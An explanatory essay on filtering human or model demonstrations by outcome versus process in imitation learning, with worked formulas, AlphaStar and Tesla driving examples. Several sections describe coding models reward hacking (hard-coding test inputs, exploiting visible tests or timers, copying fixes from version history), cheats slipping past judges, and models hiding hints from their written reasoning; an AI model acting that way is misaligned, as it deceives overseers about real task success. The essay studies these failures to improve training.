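# Filtering Human Demonstrations by Outcome or by Process When Training AI by Imitation

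## Imitation training and the two ways to choose what is imitated

Imitation learning trains an AI system to do a task by having it copy recorded examples. Each example is called a demonstration, and whoever produced it is the demonstrator. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models, and in each case someone has to decide which demonstrations the system should copy. One way is to choose by outcome, keeping demonstrations in which the car arrived without a crash or the program passed its tests. Another is to choose by process, which means checking whether the driver looked before turning, or whether the programmer found the cause of the bug before changing anything. The choice matters because the system learns bad habits as readily as good ones.

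### Behavior cloning

The basic form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a demonstrator's actions. Suppose engineers record a person driving. Many times a second, they store the situation (camera images, speed) and the driver's action (steering angle, pedals). The full sequence from one drive is a trajectory, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, write as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), where s is a situation and a is an action. The network assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation, and training adjusts the network to make the action the driver took more probable. The trained network is called the policy, written π(a|s). When it drives a car, it uses these probabilities to choose an action in each new situation.

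For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs are unbroken if there are three boxes of twelve and five eggs are broken. A person might write this solution: 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31, so 31 eggs. The written working before the answer is called a reasoning trace. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to make each token of the solution more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this with human-written solutions to grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

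Imitation training does not evaluate whether the recorded actions were good. It lowers the average of −log π(a|s) over those actions, and for any situation that recurs, that average is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' own frequencies. If drivers stop fully at an empty junction 900 times in 1,000 and roll through the other 100 times, a perfect imitator rolls through one time in ten. Always taking the most probable action fixes this only when the correct action is the most common one. If drivers had rolled through 900 times in 1,000, the car would roll through every time. Real networks also add errors of their own. Better training removes those, but removing the demonstrators' errors requires changing the data.

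The demonstrator can also be a model. Much recent training data for coding and office tasks consists of recorded attempts by strong models, which weaker models then learn to copy. Because the strong models first learned from human text, the weaker ones indirectly pick up some human habits.

### The two filters

An outcome filter keeps or drops a demonstration by its result alone. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) gives the rule in its barest form, for expert-generated reasoning traces: a number m equals 1 if the trace's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and only traces with m = 1 contribute to training. The paper's argument for dropping the rest is that a trace with a wrong answer is a failed line of reasoning, and that copying it would pull against another part of the training, which rewards right answers. (Keeping only successes also shifts the policy's probabilities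 in a way that simple algebra describes.)

A process filter keeps or drops a demonstration, or part of one, based on how the demonstrator reached the result. The test is whether the actions made sense given what the demonstrator could know at the time. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, built a nearly pure process filter. They had the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt 1,535 tasks in a command-line terminal, twice each, and gave the full record of every attempt to a second model without the final score. The second model checked that the record was coherent and free of cheating, that the actions responded to evidence such as error messages, and that the work was connected enough to be worth learning from. The filter could keep a failed attempt, but it rejected any that relied on leaked answers. It was lenient, keeping 2,852 of the 3,070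 attempts.

Crossing good and bad process with good and bad result gives four cases.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | *Driving:* the driver slows before a blind bend and gets round it safely. *Code:* the programmer reproduces the bug, finds its cause, repairs it, and the tests pass. | *Driving:* the driver waits at a red light and a truck hits the car from behind. *Code:* the programmer repairs the real cause, but a test fails because it depends on a server that is down. |
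| **Unsound process** | *Driving:* the driver runs a red light while reading a message, and the crossing happens to be empty. *Code:* the programmer changes a line by guesswork, and the tests happen to pass. | *Driving:* the driver takes the bend too fast in rain and leaves the road. *Code:* the programmer ignores the error messages, repeats the same edit, and the tests still fail. |

Outcome and process filters both keep sound attempts that succeeded and drop unsound attempts that failed. An outcome filter also keeps lucky successes, in which an unsound attempt happened to work, while a process filter also keeps sound attempts that failed. If two teams filter the same pool of whole trajectories, one by each rule, their training data can differ only in these last two groups.

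Lucky successes are not rare. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 320 everyday professional tasks and had a model grade both the result and each turn of the work. They found that 21.2% were lucky passes, presumably as a share of the runs with passing results. In one lucky pass, the agent earned a perfect score for its result but only 0.38 out of 1 for its process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches and then found the answer by chance. For training data, Wu and colleagues keep a trajectory only if the answer is right and its process score is at least 0.65. This applies both filters, so it discards sound failures as well as lucky successes.

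### What is judged, at what grain, and by whom

When filtering demonstrations, people can choose separately what to judge (the result or the conduct), how large a piece to judge at once (a whole trajectory, a segment, or a single step), and who or what does the judging. People often read "process" as "step by step, by a human expert", which combines these three choices.

Zou and colleagues judge conduct, but they give one verdict per trajectory. For one of their scoring models, Uesato and colleagues gave every step an outcome label, which recorded only whether the final answer was correct.

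The size of the unit being filtered matters because a single attempt can mix good and bad steps. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that had strong early turns but scored zero on its task because it kept failing to check its results and finally submitted unverified work. A filter on whole trajectories must either keep or discard all of those turns together. *Iris* (2026), which trains a search agent, first discards whole trajectories and then marks poor turns in the remaining ones, such as a redundant search or a call to a tool that does not exist. In *SWE-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) work with segments, which are runs of consecutive steps that share one purpose, on the grounds that a single step often shows too little to reveal its purpose.

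The usual way to handle a bad step is loss masking, which keeps the step in the text as context but does not train the model to reproduce it. Deleting the step would leave later steps responding to something that is no longer there. With masking, training minimizes −Σ mₜ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the token at position t and mₜ is 0 for every token in a masked step.

A test can check a result, and a fixed rule can check conduct, without a person or model involved. Zheng and colleagues give a coding run credit for its workflow if the agent inspects the project before its first edit and runs a check after its last one. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares an agent's steps with a human developer's finished fix, to see whether they uncovered the evidence needed to arrive at an equivalent fix. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first step containing a major mistake.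 A model is cheaper than people, and with a detailed scoring guide its scores can come close to theirs. The grader in *ClawTrack*, for example, correlated at 0.91 with averaged human scores.

None of these judges can observe the demonstrator's thinking, and most human demonstrations record only actions, not reasons. A driving log shows that the driver braked, but not whether the driver saw the child on the curb or was slowing down to find a radio station. In such data, "sound reasoning" can only mean visible conduct that a competent observer would endorse given the information available. If the demonstrator also wrote down reasons, the judge can check them, but they may not be the reasons that led to the action. *The Silent Judge* (2025) points to experiments in which models received the correct answer as a hint, often followed it, and rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning. This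 limit may matter less for imitation than it seems, because the system in training also learns only from the record, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to trust the reasons the trained system later writes.

### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out tend to let the outcome affect how they judge the decision, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. In one account, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the physician had the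 same information in both versions.

The experiment had only twenty students, but its finding has held up in larger studies. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports the same pattern in a panel of over 2,000 people, with average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

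Results are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. Their experiments ruled out that inference by stating the odds. A reviewer watching a crash on video does not know whether the driver had seen the cyclist, and the crash makes it more likely that the driver had not. This seems to me the respectable case for an outcome filter, because when the record shows little of the conduct, the result may be the best evidence of it available.

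Model judges have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) draws on a catalogue of biases that includes "fallacy oversight", in which the judge overlooks faulty reasoning because the final result is correct. The catalogue's example is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. Zou and colleagues withheld the final score from their judge, which helps only in part because the record still contains the output of any tests the agent ran.

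### The Ought essay and the plainest objection to it

The contrast between process and outcome became common in AI research largely through *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organization that was building an AI research assistant. The essay covers how to build and train whole systems, not just how to filter demonstrations. Stuhlmüller and Byun call a system outcome-based if its training signal comes from final results, and process-based if it consists of steps that people can understand and those steps are themselves supervised. Engineers relied on process in a similar way with the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work before it had produced a single image because they understood the plan and the parts.

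Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process. Many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, don't produce results in time to learn from them. And a capable system trained on a measure of results will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing what people wanted. One of their examples amounts to imitation with a process filter, though they don't call it that. One could train an AI business adviser on returns, so that it favors actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good to a careful human supervisor in advance.

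The most obvious objection to filtering by process is that judgments of process are expensive and can be wrong. Uesato and colleagues, who ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, used only one set of problems, partly because of the cost of recruiting qualified annotators. Even on grade-school arithmetic, they discarded about 20% of the step labels because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on automated step-by-step scoring while developing its R1 model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to tell whether a step was correct, and impossible to stop the model from gaming the scorer. The gaming arose in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things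 repeatedly and adapts to whatever scores well. Filtering finished recordings once gives a model much less chance to adapt, though repeated rounds of generating and filtering would bring some of the problem back.

### Two harms: reward hacking and inherited mistakes

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success while defeating its purpose, for example by writing code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has an exploitable flaw, and acknowledges that these overlap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites cases from METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, in which models exploited visible tests, cached answers or the timer that measured their speed.

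The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, and plain behavior cloning has no reward to hack. An outcome filter introduces one, because it keeps demonstrations that pass a test of success, and a demonstration that passes the test by cheating enters the training data as an example of good work. Zheng and colleagues screen for one such cheat, in which a coding agent looks up the finished repair in the project's version history. A process filter can catch this, but its judge can also be gamed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training against a model that scored helpfulness. Where that model had systematic biases, answers could earn high scores while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

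An inherited mistake is an error that a trained system makes because its demonstrators made it, like the rolling stop at the empty junction. It involves no cheating, and the two filters miss different cases of it. An outcome filter removes only mistakes that spoil the result, and rolling through an empty junction almost never does. A process filter removes only mistakes that the judge recognizes, and the judge may miss the rolling stop if it is a person who drives the same way or a model that learned from people who do.

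Leaving mistakes in the data and labeling them as mistakes may not stop a model from imitating them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed two older language models, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, research summaries about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered the models bets. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the more loss-averse the models' choices were, even when the text described the tendency as a bias. This is weak evidence about training, because the summaries were in the prompt and the instructions told the models to use only the information provided.

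## What training only on successes does to a policy

Training on attempts selected by outcome makes a model use its more successful methods more often, even though the filter doesn't compare methods. Suppose a coding model tries to fix similar bugs 1,000 times. In 500 attempts it begins by reproducing the bug, and 60% of those pass the tests. In the other 500 it begins by editing a line that looks like the cause, and 30% of those pass. The filter keeps 300 attempts of the first kind and 150 of the second. A model that copies these 450 faithfully will begin by reproducing the bug two thirds of the time, up from half.

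### The filtered policy by Bayes' rule

Write π₀(a|s) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s, whether the demonstrator is one person, a crowd or a model. Write Q(s,a) for the probability that the attempt succeeds once the demonstrator has taken that action. V(s) is the probability of success from situation s overall, which is the average of Q over the actions the demonstrator takes there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a among the successful attempts is

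π₊(a|s) = P(a|s) × P(success|s,a) / P(success|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s).

Filtering multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate, and dividing by V(s) makes the new probabilities add up to one. Behavior cloning on the filtered data then trains the policy toward π₊, because a perfect imitator reproduces the frequencies in its data.

Filtering can't introduce a better way of working that no demonstrator used, because an action no demonstrator took keeps a probability of zero. It also can't raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/V(s), where V(s) is the demonstrators' average success rate in situation s, because no action's success rate exceeds 1. The amount of data the filter discards doesn't determine how much the policy changes. If every action in a situation succeeds 1% of the time, the filter discards 99% of the attempts and leaves the policy unchanged.

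Engineers often run the procedure in rounds. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a loop that runs a robot's current policy, keeps the trajectories that reached the goal, retrains on them, and repeats with the updated policy. The first policy comes from ordinary behavior cloning, and each later one is trained to imitate the robot's own successful trajectories.

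*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, groups filtering with two related methods, weighting and conditioning. Weighting keeps every action in the data but gives better actions more influence in training. Conditioning gives the policy the desired level of performance as an extra input, which users set high. When the result is pass or fail, a conditioned policy that has learned perfectly and is asked for a "pass" behaves exactly like π₊, so findings about conditioning usually apply to filtering too.

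### Russo's results

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes what this update achieves and starts with an example where it achieves almost nothing. A player chooses between two slot machines at random. The first pays out with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505, so the player wins half the time. Of these wins, 49.5% come from the first machine and 50.5% from the second. A policy that copies the wins therefore succeeds with probability 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always choosing the second machine would succeed with probability 0.505, so copying the wins closes 1% of the gap. Each exact repetition of the update multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by 0.505/0.495, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

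The filter did so little because the choice of machine hardly affected the result. Russo measures this with a quantity called action-influence, which is the variance of the success rates across the demonstrator's actions, divided by the square of their average:

I(s) = Varₐ[Q(s,a)] / V(s)².

For the two machines it is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. It is zero if the demonstrator always does the same thing, or if all the demonstrator's actions work equally well.

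Russo's main theorem connects filtering to trust-region methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These look for the policy with the largest estimated gain within a set distance of the old policy, because estimates from old data become unreliable farther away. Russo proves that π₊ is an exact solution to one such problem:

maximize Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − V(s)]

subject to Σₛ d⁺(s) χ²(π, π₀; s) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) I(s).

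Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to situation s in an attempt, and d⁺(s) is the same number for successful attempts. The first line estimates the gain from how much better than average the new policy's actions are. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σₐ (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s). Because of the division by π₀, raising the probability of an action the demonstrator rarely took adds a lot to the distance, while dropping a common one adds little. In most trust-region methods an engineer sets the allowed distance, but here the data determine it through the action-influence on the right-hand side.

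The second result is an identity that holds in every situation:

(average Q under π₊ − V(s)) / V(s) = χ²(π₊, π₀; s) = I(s).

The relative gain from switching to the filtered policy for one action equals both the distance the policy moves and the action-influence. For the slot machines, all three are 0.0001. Russo suggests using the distance as a diagnostic, since a small distance means a small improvement and engineers can compute it from the old and new models without running either on new tasks.

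π₊ therefore does no worse than the old policy. From every situation, the relative rise in the chance of success is at least I(s), which is never negative. By the identity, taking one action from π₊ and then returning to the old policy can't lower that chance. Taking the next action from π₊ as well can't lower it either, and so on to the end of the attempt.

Russo also shows how close filtering is to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. If θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, ℓ for the imitation loss on successful attempts and ρ for the success rate, then at the start of training

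−∇ℓ(θ) = ∇ρ(θ) / ρ.

The first small step of imitating successes therefore points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. The two methods differ only in step size if engineers collect fresh attempts after every step, but if they keep training on one batch, the policy moves toward the fixed target π₊ instead. So an outcome filter creates the same incentive for reward hacking as reinforcement learning on the same test, but applies it in larger, less frequent updates.

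All of this assumes unlimited data and a network that learns π₊ perfectly, and real training has neither. If the best action appears in 1% of the successes and the filter keeps 50 of them, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 contains it. Russo bounds the effect of imperfect learning for tasks like text generation, where the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation. If the network's loss exceeds the best possible by Δ per attempt, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to ten percentage points, which is many times the gain in the slot-machine example.

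The guarantee also assumes a single definition of success. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) had earlier derived the same reweighting and studied the effect of relabeling attempts with whatever they achieved. If a robot told to put a cup on the shelf leaves it on the table, the recording becomes a demonstration of putting cups on tables. This saves data, but it pools actions the robot took while pursuing different goals. The paper shows that training on the relabeled data first averages the policies for all the goals and then reweights the average by success. The averaging can lower performance more than the reweighting raises it. In the paper's simplest example, with one situation and two goals, performance fell by about 13%.

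This averaging matters more when the data are skewed. Correcting for it improved the median result by only 3% on an existing set of robot-style tasks. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data in those tasks, the median improvement was 149% with skewed actions and 62% with skewed goals. For a single goal, they found that repeated exact rounds do reach the best policy.

### Luck

Over many attempts, an outcome filter favors methods that succeed more often, which limits the harm from the lucky successes it keeps. If guesswork fixes a bug 10% of the time and careful diagnosis fixes it 90% of the time, each round of filtering and training multiplies the odds of diagnosis over guesswork by nine. Problems arise when the filter's definition of success omits something people care about, such as how much damage a method does when it fails.

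Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this problem with a small gambling game that has three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player picks among the three at random. If an engineer keeps only the runs that earned 1, the player took the safe action in two thirds of them and won the second gamble in the rest. A policy cloned from these runs copies that mix and earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17 on average, although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. More recordings don't help, because the proportions stay the same.

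Russo's guarantee holds even here, since the chance of earning 1 rises from 50% for the random player to 83% for the clone. But the filter discarded the runs in which the gamble lost, so the clone learned from data in which gambling always wins. A second round would shrink the gamble's share to one fifth and raise the average to 0.3, but only if someone lets the clone play again and accepts its losses, which are much less tolerable on a road than in a game.

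Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in two real games, using conditioning instead of a filter. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who just stacked pieces there, relying on the opponent not to block. On a scale where 1 means winning every game, a policy conditioned on winning averaged 0.8 with one kind of network and 0.24 with a simpler one. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, the conditioned policy scored 0.57.

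Their remedy, a method called ESPER, still uses only results, but it judges each run by the average result of runs like it. It sorts trajectories into groups so that a trajectory's group reveals nothing about how the chance events turned out, then labels each trajectory with its group's average score. In the gambling game, all runs that took the same gamble would share one poor label, including the ones that won. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four with both networks and 0.81 in 2048.

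Return thresholding raises a related problem. When attempts are scored instead of marked as passes or failures, engineers often keep only those above some cutoff, or the top few percent. Russo compares this with a method that preserves the original aim by treating a score of 0.7, for example, as a success with probability 0.7. Raising the average score is then the same as raising the success rate, so the guarantee applies to the average score.

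Russo's example has 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1, and a player who chooses among them at random. One machine is steady and averages 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, usually paying close to 0 or close to 1. A fairly high cutoff works well, better than the faithful method. With a cutoff of 0.8, the steady machine passes 92% of the time and a volatile machine from the middle of Russo's range passes 30% of the time, a wider gap than the one between their averages. But with a cutoff of 0.99, the steady machine passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one 6.4%. The filter then favors volatile machines over the best one, and the average score falls below that of the random player. The same can happen to an engineer who keeps only the highest-scoring demonstrations.

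Chance also affects which situations appear in the filtered data. Russo shows that d⁺(s) = d(s) × V(s)/ρ, where d⁺(s) and d(s) are a situation's shares of the successful data and the full data, V(s) is the chance of success from that situation, and ρ is the overall success rate. If half of all attempts succeed, but only 10% succeed after the car skids, then skids appear in the successful data a fifth as often as in the full data. In text generation this does no harm, because a policy that copies the successes also avoids the bad situations. On ice, a driver who does everything right can still skid, and a policy trained only on successes has less data on skids from which to learn how to recover.

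### Illustration: a risky habit that rarely causes a crash

The following numbers are invented. Suppose human drivers show some bad habit in 60% of recorded drives, and that it raises the risk of a crash from 1 in a million drives to 2 in a million. An engineer removes every drive that ended in a crash and trains on the rest. By the formula, the habit's new share is

0.6 × 0.999998 / (0.6 × 0.999998 + 0.4 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.5999998.

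The habit keeps its 60% share because, although it doubles the risk of a crash, it lowers the success rate by only one part in a million. It would take about 405,000 rounds of filtering to bring the habit down to 50%. Rolling through stop signs is plausibly a habit of this kind. In the theory, this counts as a harmless failure because the policy stays the same, but that is a problem for someone who wanted to remove an inherited mistake.

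The discarded drives were more informative than the ones the engineer kept. Of the 1.6 crashes expected in a million drives, 1.2 involve the habit, so it appears in 75% of crashes but 60% of drives. Even so, collecting enough crashes to establish that difference would take many millions of drives. A reviewer who knows that the habit is dangerous can find it in the first afternoon of footage, which is the practical reason to use a process filter wherever failures are rare.

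### Illustration: a cheat that always passes

A small share of cheating can grow quickly under the same formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding model cheats in 5% of its attempts, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test inputs. Cheating attempts always pass, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Engineers retrain the model on the passing attempts, then repeat the process with fresh ones. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

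| | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that honestly solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| After round 1 | 11.6% | 47.0% | 35.3% |
| After round 2 | 24.8% | 54.9% | 30.1% |
| After round 3 | 45.1% | 67.1% | 21.9% |

An engineer who watches only the pass rate sees steady progress, while the share of tasks the model really solves falls by almost half. Cheats grow more slowly if each round's training set also includes the successes from earlier rounds, as in the robot loop described above. After the second round, they are at 18.5% instead of 24.8%.

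Harder tasks make this worse. If honest attempts passed only 2% of the time, the cheat's share would jump from 5% to 72% in a single round. Filtering is conservative, as Russo describes it, about actions that make little difference to the result. A cheat that always works on a task where honest attempts nearly always fail makes a large difference, so filtering increases its share quickly.

Now suppose a judge acts as a process filter, reading every attempt, catching 80% of the cheats, and wrongly dropping 10% of the honest work, whether or not it passed. Out of 1,000 original attempts, the judge keeps 10 of the 50 cheats and 855 of the 950 honest attempts. Used alone, the process filter leaves 1.2% cheats. If the engineers then apply the outcome filter, it removes 60% of the remaining honest attempts and none of the cheats, leaving 10 cheats among 352 attempts, or 2.8%.

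So in this illustration the outcome filter undoes part of the judge's work. The illustration is unfair to it in one respect, because it gives every honest attempt the same 40% chance. Real honest attempts vary in skill, and an outcome filter shifts the data toward the more skillful ones. That is a good reason to use both filters, provided the judge is accurate enough. With both in place, cheating declines only if

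(share of cheats the judge misses) / (share of honest work the judge keeps) < honest pass rate.

Here 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22, which is below 0.40. The share of cheats therefore keeps falling, to 1.6% after the second round and 0.9% after the third. If honest attempts passed only 10% of the time, the judge would have to catch 91% of cheats to stop their share from growing.

The calculation also assumes that the judge misses cheats at random. Suppose instead that the judge always catches four kinds of cheat out of five and never recognizes the fifth. After the first round, all the remaining cheats are of the fifth kind, so the judge catches none of them. Their share grows from 2.8% to 7.5% and then to 18.4%. An 80% catch rate measured once, on the original data, would look the same in both cases, so engineers who filter in rounds need to measure it again with an independent check.

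### What the guarantee of no degradation covers

In the cheating example, the pass rate rose every round, as Russo's theorem requires. The theorem applies to whatever event the engineers used as the filter. In the formula for π₊, Q(s,a) is the probability of passing the tests, regardless of what the tests were for.

Russo gives a formula for the damage. Call the filter's criterion the proxy, and compare the policy it produces with the one that a filter on true success would have produced. In any given situation, the ratio of their first-step gains in true success is

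gain with proxy / gain with true success = √(I_proxy / I_true) × correlation.

The correlation measures whether actions that score above average on the proxy also have above-average true success. A proxy can outperform true success as a filter if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply and the correlation stays high. This explains the moderate cutoff in the example with 100 machines. If the correlation is negative, the filter makes the policy worse, and does so faster when the proxy separates actions more sharply.

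With the cheat, the correlation is −1 because there are only two kinds of action and the proxy ranks them the wrong way round. A filter on true success would remove all the cheats at once and raise the share of tasks solved from 38% to 40%. The square root is about 1.33, so the test filter should lower that share by 1.33 times as much, or 2.7 points, which matches the fall to 35.3% in the table.

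This weakens Russo's proposed diagnostic. The distance between the old and new policies measures the gain on the proxy, so a model that is rapidly learning to cheat will appear to be improving rapidly.

### AlphaStar: winning games by strong players

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is a well-documented case of filtering human demonstrations by outcome. Winning is both the aim of the game and the measure of success, so the gap between proxy and truth that ruins the cheating example hardly arises. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes two stages of imitation. The team first trained the system on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then continued training on 16,000 games, using only winning play by people rated above 6,200.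 This second stage raised the win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match.

The imitation-trained agents averaged a rating of 3,699 on the public ranking system, better than 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the players they copied in the second stage. Reinforcement learning then raised AlphaStar's rating to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

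The second-stage filter selects for both winning and player skill, and the rise from 87% to 96% doesn't show how much each contributed. Winning may well have contributed less. The ranking system pairs players of similar ability, so strong and weak players both win about half their games, and a filter on wins alone would keep about the same share of each player's games. Such a filter also has little effect on choices that barely change the chance of winning. Under the formula for π₊, if one choice among thousands raises that chance from 50% to 51%, keeping only wins makes the choice just 2% more common.

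A player's rating also summarizes results, but over many games, so a lucky win barely affects it. In that respect, the rating filter resembles the group averages that Paster and colleagues used. But it isn't based on how players play, and it keeps every habit that strong players share, including any that don't help them win.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two criteria. They trained agents from scratch on different selections of human games and tested each against a built-in opponent. Training on all games by players rated above 3,500 (about 2.8 million recordings) gave a win rate of 84%. Restricting the data to players above 6,000 (about 65,000 recordings) lowered it to 65%, and keeping only those players' wins (about 32,000) lowered it to 51%. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the declines to the loss of data. Training on the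 full set first and then on wins by players above 6,200 gave 89%, the highest of the four.

They trained only one agent per selection, so small differences may be noise, but the drop from 84% to 51% is large. Selecting better demonstrations helped only after the network had learned the basics from a large pool of more ordinary ones. Mathieu and colleagues also favored skill without discarding more data, by giving the network each player's rating as an input during training and setting it to the maximum when the agent played. Neither team reports a second stage that used all of the top players' games, including losses, which would show what filtering for wins added.

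## Tesla's use of human graders to choose driving clips

The AlphaStar team could pick out strong players because every game of StarCraft has a winner. Driving has no such score, and nearly every trip ends safely. When Tesla began training its cars to imitate its customers, it had people watch the recordings and grade the driving, which is a process filter on human demonstrations. Stop signs are a hard case for this filter because most drivers may share the same bad habit there.

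### Grading customers' driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person behind the wheel supervises. For years, Tesla's software identified lane markings, pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images, then applied rules that engineers had written by hand. In *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of the 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, Walter Isaacson describes how Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, later worked with colleagues on a "neural network path planner", which chose the car's path by imitating what people had done in similar situations.

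By early 2023, the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff said learning from these videos would not limit the planner to average human driving, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the team trained the planner on videos that showed such driving.

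The team found that the planner worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips, and got really good after 1.5 million. Grading 1.5 million clips at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's full-time work, and the rejected clips would add to that. The clip count is hard to reconcile with 10 million frames, which would leave about seven frames per clip. The Tesla news site Teslarati reported 10 million clips instead. Software also helped the labelers, at least by August 2023. According to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), Musk said that ordinary code and AI together curated the training videos.

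Outsiders know the grading standard only through Musk's phrase. Tesla has not published the rubric or any measure of how often two labelers agree about the same clip. It also has not published a comparison of planners trained on graded and ungraded clips, so outsiders can't tell how much the grading improved the driving. The benefit isn't obvious, because a strict filter also shrinks the data. In StarCraft, Mathieu and colleagues got worse agents when they trained from scratch on only the best players' games.

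### Why crashes could not do the choosing

Dropping every clip that ended in a crash, instead of using graders, would have changed almost nothing in Tesla's data. If each clip lasted half a minute at 30 miles an hour, 1.5 million clips would cover 375,000 miles. Tesla's engineers later supervised FSD for more than twice that distance in eight European countries, about 793,000 miles, without a collision that the company blamed on the software. That figure comes from *Article 39*, Tesla's dashboard of safety data for European regulators. A crash filter might have removed only a handful of 1.5 million randomly chosen clips, and habits that seldom cause a crash would have remained about as common in the data.

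An engineer could instead filter on more frequent warning signs, such as the automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration and hard cornering that Tesla's dashboard counts. But a filter on harsh maneuvers would discard a clip of a driver braking hard for a child in the road and keep one of a driver rolling gently through an empty junction. A person watching the first clip can usually tell that the driver did well.

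Graders can also recognize when breaking a rule is the right thing to do. Shroff showed Musk the planner crossing lane lines to get through a road littered with trash cans and fallen traffic cones. A filter that rejected every clip with a crossed lane line would remove the human examples of that maneuver.

Clips of only excellent driving contain few examples of getting out of trouble, though, because excellent drivers rarely get into it. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a network to copy Ross's play in a kart-racing game. After a million frames of skilled driving, the network crashed as often as it had after a few thousand. Ross then let the network drive for a few seconds at a time, took over to correct its mistakes, and retrained it on the corrections, and by the third lap it drove almost flawlessly.

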